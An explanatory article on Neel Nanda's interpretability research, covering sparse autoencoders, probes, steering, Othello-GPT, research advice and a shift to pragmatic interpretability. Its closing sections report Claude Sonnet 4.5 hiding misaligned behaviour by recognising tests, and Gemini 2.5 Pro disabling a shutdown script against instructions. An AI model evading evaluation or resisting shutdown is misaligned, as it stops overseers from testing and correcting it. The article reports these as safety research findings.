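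The other demonstration concerns hallucination. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso, Nanda and colleagues (2024) asked the Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each latent fired at the end of known and unknown names, and looked for latents that separated the two across all four types of entity.

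The best of these latents were in the middle layers. One fires on known entities such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another fires on unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the latents for unknown entities fired more often and those for known entities less often, as expected.

The researchers next asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It normally refused to answer some of them for lack of information. When they added the "unknown" direction to its activations, it refused almost every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and led the model to make up facts about an invented player called Wilson Brown. They also altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects in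 Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

These SAEs came from the base model, so chat training seems to have taught the model to refuse by using a signal that already existed. The "unknown" direction works partly by weakening the attention heads that normally fetch facts about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues steered strongly, at about twice the length of the activation itself, but they also tested ten random latents at the same strength as a control. They had used labelled examples to choose their latents, though, and could have used those labels to train a probe instead. Their result is good evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar names, but it doesn't settle whether SAEs are better than simpler methods.

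### SAEs against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, published a direct comparison of probes that use SAE latents with ordinary linear probes. They tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, even when it included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. They expected a probe that used a few SAE latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful latents should capture the harmful purpose, whereas an ordinary linear probe can also use accidental patterns in the activations.

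The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used two jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The researchers also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to repeat a harmful request in capitals. All the probes read activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

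The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes using a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, they were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

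Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored within 0.002 of the original probe on the training prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also suggested an explanation that would apply even to a perfect SAE, which is that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, only many related ones that a linear probe can combine. They became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. The linear probe also scored 0.999, so the SAEs could at best have matched it.

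SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two sets of prompts seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe generalise better as well.

Smith and colleagues said that one task wouldn't have been enough to change the team's priorities. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda also co-authored, tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that they rarely beat simpler methods. The researchers could also find dataset flaws without SAEs, for example by reading the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising until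 they found a strong baseline.

### AxBench and the replies to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering by comparing ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. It used 500 concepts for each layer tested, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

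Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. SAEs also did worse than difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as the direction. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor results to the labels, which a language model had written and which often described single words when the latent might represent something more abstract. When they used labelled examples to choose latents instead, the SAEs' average score for detecting concepts rose from 0.695 to 0.917, not far below a linear probe's 0.940, but their steering got slightly worse.

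*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered an explanation for that. Labels normally describe what makes a latent fire, which may differ from its effect on the output. In one example, a latent fires on the word "primary", but turning it up has no useful effect, and turning it up far enough makes the text collapse into "school school school". Another latent makes the model write about hair when turned up, though it doesn't fire mainly on words about hair. The first kind is common in early layers and the second in later ones. Few latents both fire on a concept and make the model write about it.

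To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues amplify a latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then check whether the words its direction favours become much more likely. Dropping the latents that fail this test improved the results on Gemma 2 9B:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
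| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, best latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best latents easily beat difference in means and come fairly close to LoRA. However, Arad and colleagues' scores were higher even before they removed any latents, so some of the gain must come from other differences in their set-up. Removing a latent also removes its concept from the average, while the other methods' averages include all 500 concepts.

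Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the latents by running posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through Gemma 2 9B and matching latents to users' tags, such as "baseball". Latents chosen and labelled this way steered about as well as LoRA on several of the site's forums, though worse than prompting. Random latents with their original labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the new selection and labels seem to explain the improvement.

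Both replies show that some latents control a model's output well, but not that an SAE will contain a good latent for a concept chosen in advance, which steering usually requires. Combining latents doesn't reliably solve this. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), none of the existing selection methods tested improved steadily as more of their top-ranked latents were added. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves described steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and thought it more useful for checking what a latent means than for running a product.

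### Nanda's change of view and the remaining uses

Nanda's research in 2024 centred on SAEs. A Google DeepMind progress update that year gave his team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic properties. He also had reservations about them. The Gemma Scope paper called them "still an immature technique" and listed testing them on real tasks as an open problem. The month the MLST episode came out, he gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on how well they worked and what their biggest problems were.

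By the time of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda considered SAEs a fairly useful tool that didn't deserve so much of the field's attention. He had once thought that they could be a "game changer", and that this possibility justified a lot of effort. He changed his mind mostly because SAEs repeatedly did worse than simple methods on practical tasks; many of the flaws he listed were already known in 2024. He had written the March post somewhat provocatively to encourage others to move on, and thought that some readers had wrongly taken it to mean that SAEs don't work.

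He still expected SAEs to help when researchers don't know what they are looking for. A probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect, but an SAE can find a concept nobody had thought of. His favourite example was an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with access to an SAE won, and one of its members, in New York, finished before colleagues on the west coast had started work. In another study, SAEs beat established methods at suggesting why people click on some headlines and not others. SAEs don't always have an advantage on this kind of task. When Nanda's students trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, SAEs often recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's outputs.

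Researchers were still using SAEs in this exploratory way in 2026. DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input and so help researchers follow a computation across layers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning changes a model internally, a task where it's hard to know in advance which concepts to train a probe for.

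## Advice on doing the research and entering the field

According to the show notes for the June 2023 episode, Nanda recommends building rigorous foundations and expecting surprises, as well as starting small and checking theories against reality. He also wants newcomers to start writing code before they do much reading.

His reasons are mostly practical. A simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, so researchers can test an idea almost as soon as they have it. They need to test their ideas because it is very easy to come up with a pleasing but false story about a network. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023), recorded a few months later, he complained about people who write detailed research proposals on toy models and never plan to check the results in a real language model.

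The host of that interview had listened to the MLST episode and thought Nanda had contradicted himself. On MLST, Nanda kept telling people to be willing to be surprised, but now he was praising researchers who start with hypotheses. Nanda thought both were right, since someone who has no expectations will find it hard to notice an odd result. He suggested learning to think of four explanations in five minutes, while assuming that they are probably all wrong.

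Nanda told The Inside View that he works in three ways. Sometimes he tests predictions of a hypothesis he believes, and sometimes he gets nervous about it and tries to disprove it. When he has no idea what is going on, he plots things and follows up whatever looks interesting, which he calls gaining "surface area". Most of his biggest insights came from this rather aimless kind of work.

### The Othello-GPT project

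Nanda published a detailed account of how he found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues had needed nonlinear probes to read the board, which bothered him because a powerful enough probe can work out the board from the list of moves, even if the network never does. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda wrote that the network might store the board in a nonlinear form, or it might store something simpler as directions, from which the probe computed the colours.

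He expected the second, but the success of Li and colleagues' edits to the board made him less sure. The first would have made him notably more pessimistic about the whole field. Chris Olah had predicted the second, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, favoured the first.

Nanda knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing it against a computer. He then measured how much each layer contributed to the scores for legal moves and looked at attention patterns, but made little progress. He noticed that some heads attended only to every other move, but missed the significance.

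Activation patching worked better. Nanda took the first 30 moves of one game and changed the last move, which made a particular square illegal for the next player. He would have preferred to compare two games with similar boards and different histories, but he couldn't think of a good way to construct them. He then copied activations from the original run into the altered one to see which restored that square's score. Copying one neuron in layer 5 alone recovered 75% of the score.

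To find out what this neuron responded to, he ran 50 games and averaged the boards at the 30 moves where it fired most strongly. Some of those boards had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game, the neuron's firing depended on whose turn it was. When he swapped the colours on alternate moves, the boards matched, with the opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's on E2.

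This suggested that linear probes had failed because researchers trained them on both players' turns together. Nanda's instinct was to check more neurons first, but he was late for work. He went straight to training two linear probes, one for Black's turns and one for White's, and guessed the layer and training settings.

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own turns, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once Nanda reversed its output. The hypothesis could easily have failed this test. If the representation had been truly nonlinear, linear probes should still have done poorly after he separated the turns. If the network had stored absolute colours, a probe trained on Black's turns should have worked on White's without reversing its output.

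Nanda then reversed one square's value inside the network, and the predicted moves changed to match the new board. He called this the weakest part of the investigation, because it needed some tuning and he had tried it on only a few examples. He and his colleagues tested it systematically in their later paper.

The main results took about 20 hours over two and a half days, and the write-up took much longer. Nanda wasn't sure that beginners should copy his speed. He already had a good sense of which algorithms suit a transformer, he was using a software library he had written, and he thought he had been lucky. This is also a single example, and he probably would not have written a three-part account of a project that produced no results.

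### Getting started

In an early guide, Nanda advised newcomers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. After learning the basics, they could replicate a paper, try an open problem or read more widely. A new version, published in September 2025, sets much firmer time limits and tells people to learn the bare minimum before starting research, then pick up the rest as they need it.

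The first stage should take no more than a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Learners build a small transformer from scratch and practise four techniques on a model such as GPT-2 Small: activation patching, linear probes, using (but not training) sparse autoencoders, and finding the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or latent. In one exercise, they get a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, use the difference in mean activations to steer GPT-2 Small, and ask another model whether its text has become happier. Nanda warns academics in particular against spending months reading papers before they write any code.

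Nanda suggests spending the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying yet about whether they are original or important. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try a different approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. When a project ends, he suggests spending at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently.

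After that, projects gradually get longer but are still divided into sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, learners drop the project by default unless it looks really promising. Nanda advises them to start checking at this stage whether somebody has already done the work, and to write up their results in public. He values a careful negative result more than a weakly supported positive one. He assumes most research findings are false until shown otherwise, and is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is "substantially false".

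He puts the stages in this order because some skills give much faster feedback than others. A bug shows up within minutes, but it can take months to discover that a project wasn't worth doing. This makes research taste, the intuitions that help experienced researchers choose good problems, slow to learn. Beginners can get by without it if they extend a published paper or ask a mentor for a problem. They should be wary of their enthusiasm, since people tend to become confident about their ideas well before they can recognise bad ones.

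Language models barely feature in the early guide, but by 2025 Nanda thought that anyone entering the field without using them was making a mistake. He told 80,000 Hours that people use them too passively. Reading a summary of a paper, for example, can leave people thinking they understand it when they don't. He prefers to explain the paper to the model in his own words and ask what he got wrong. Because models tend to flatter the user, he suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the explanation and wants brutally honest criticism. He advises people working through a coding tutorial to write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor, but says they can let an agent write code that they will never build on. He expected this advice to go out of date quickly.

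He also considers finding a mentor very important. When he started supervising people, he was surprised how much difference a weekly meeting made, and he thinks one of the most useful things he does is press them to abandon projects that aren't working. On 80,000 Hours he advised writing to the first author of a paper, or someone who joined a team six months ago, instead of the most famous person in an area, who is less likely to have time. The email should be short, with the request and the sender's best work near the top. Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, a programme in which newcomers spend several months on research with an experienced supervisor.

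He has no PhD, and joked in the same interview that the most important thing he had done was not waste five years on one. But in his written advice he admits that his own career biases him, and says a PhD is right for some people. Employers mainly want evidence that is hard to fake, and he thinks good published research provides it, whether the author did it in a prestigious PhD programme or alone.

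### Evidence that the advice works

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years. Wiblin thought seven of them were now doing important work at frontier AI companies, and that several had important government or regulatory roles. Some of their projects produced well-known results. The work on how models recognise familiar names began as a MATS project on hallucination, and Ferrando and Obeso found the relevant latents by accident.

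This is a good record, but there is no comparison group, so nobody knows how similar people would have done with another mentor, or by reading for six months first. MATS participants also have to apply, and many applicants to Nanda's part of the programme spend a weekend on a small research project before selection, so they are not typical beginners. Nanda noticed that his students had become much better within about six months, but he thought better language models accounted for a good part of the improvement.

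Timing also matters. Nanda attributed his success mostly to luck, because someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced people without being unusually good. In 2023 he told The Inside View that 30 to 50 people worked on mechanistic interpretability. By 2025 Wiblin put the number in the hundreds, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that reverse-engineering alone had the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. People who join later can't expect the same advantage. The best argument for starting with code and short projects is still that they give quick feedback, and the careers of Nanda's students add only a little evidence for this approach.

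### From reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability

According to the show notes for the 2023 MLST interview, Nanda was hopeful about ambitious reverse-engineering and wary of people who sounded certain that the danger from AI was high or low. That year he told The Inside View that researchers could probably, in principle, answer most reasonable questions about why GPT-4 did something. He thought the main obstacle was that people were still bad at interpretability, not that the models were inherently incomprehensible. He also said it would be embarrassing if AI killed everyone and people could have seen it coming by looking inside, but hadn't tried hard enough.

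By the time Nanda spoke to 80,000 Hours in July 2025, he had given up on reaching a near-complete understanding of models. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He still expected models to contain many obscure heuristics alongside the structure that people can understand. Researchers can ignore these heuristics for many purposes, but not if they want to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, since the deception could be in the part they haven't explained. He doubted that any other method could provide this guarantee either.

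Nanda still thought interpretability could make AI safer. It could help reveal whether a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Probes take so little compute that they can monitor a model every time someone uses it. When a model does something alarming, researchers can use interpretability to investigate whether the behavior was deliberate.

In December 2025, his team described how to choose such problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda (2025) presented the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers begin with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, which the team calls a "North Star". They can't test their methods on future models, so they look for a proxy task, a problem on a current model where success would convince them that they were getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first,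 such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and turn to more complicated ones only if these fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the work that had gone into them.

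The 8% is hard to interpret because steering might cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. The team acknowledged that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. Several other vectors completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested, without leading it to blackmail anyone in the test scenario.

In another case, the DeepMind team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told it would be shut down before it finished them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

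The emphasis on proxy tasks comes partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The researchers thought they had wasted time in 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be. They learned more from comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. But a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss models that lie more skillfully.

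The team still allows open-ended projects, but aims to find out within two weeks whether one is going anywhere, and then looks for a prediction to test. Lindsey is more relaxed about this. He finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result, but not much help in finding one. A project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. It eventually led to the discovery of a direction in the activations that might make a model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind researchers thought this approach suited Lindsey's team, which has excellent research taste and early access to new models, but that most people need more structure.

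### The case for understanding the whole model

Some safety researchers worry that this way of choosing problems will lead people away from the most important ones. Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Supporters of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress comes from people working on more limited problems. The DeepMind team also argues that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, which people take faster when they get feedback. The historical examples are also selective, because people tend to forget the open-ended projects that failed. Still, the examples show that a strict demand for early results could have ruled out some very valuable work.

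*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a different objection. Interpretability usually requires more resources than methods that look only at a model's outputs, but under the new approach it has to beat them on the same measures. So the research that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it explains little. The essay adds that tools that turn activations into written descriptions fail on both counts, because they can describe thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving scores.

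Nanda's team had already argued that a proxy task can measure understanding. For example, researchers can try to find a model's hidden goal, as the teams in Anthropic's experiment did, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. That only partly answers the objection, because someone can find the goal just by questioning the model, without learning anything about how it works. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes the middle position that researchers should judge explanations both by how well they explain a model and by what they let people do.

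Full reverse-engineering would also provide evidence that researchers haven't missed anything important, which partial methods can't. The DeepMind team doesn't want everyone to stop trying, and accepts that the ambitious approach might work with more time and money. But it sees serious obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and other parts of a model can compensate when researchers disable one. A model that reasons at length and uses tools is also much more complicated than one that predicts a single token. Goodfire's work on neurons has since given the ambitious approach some support.
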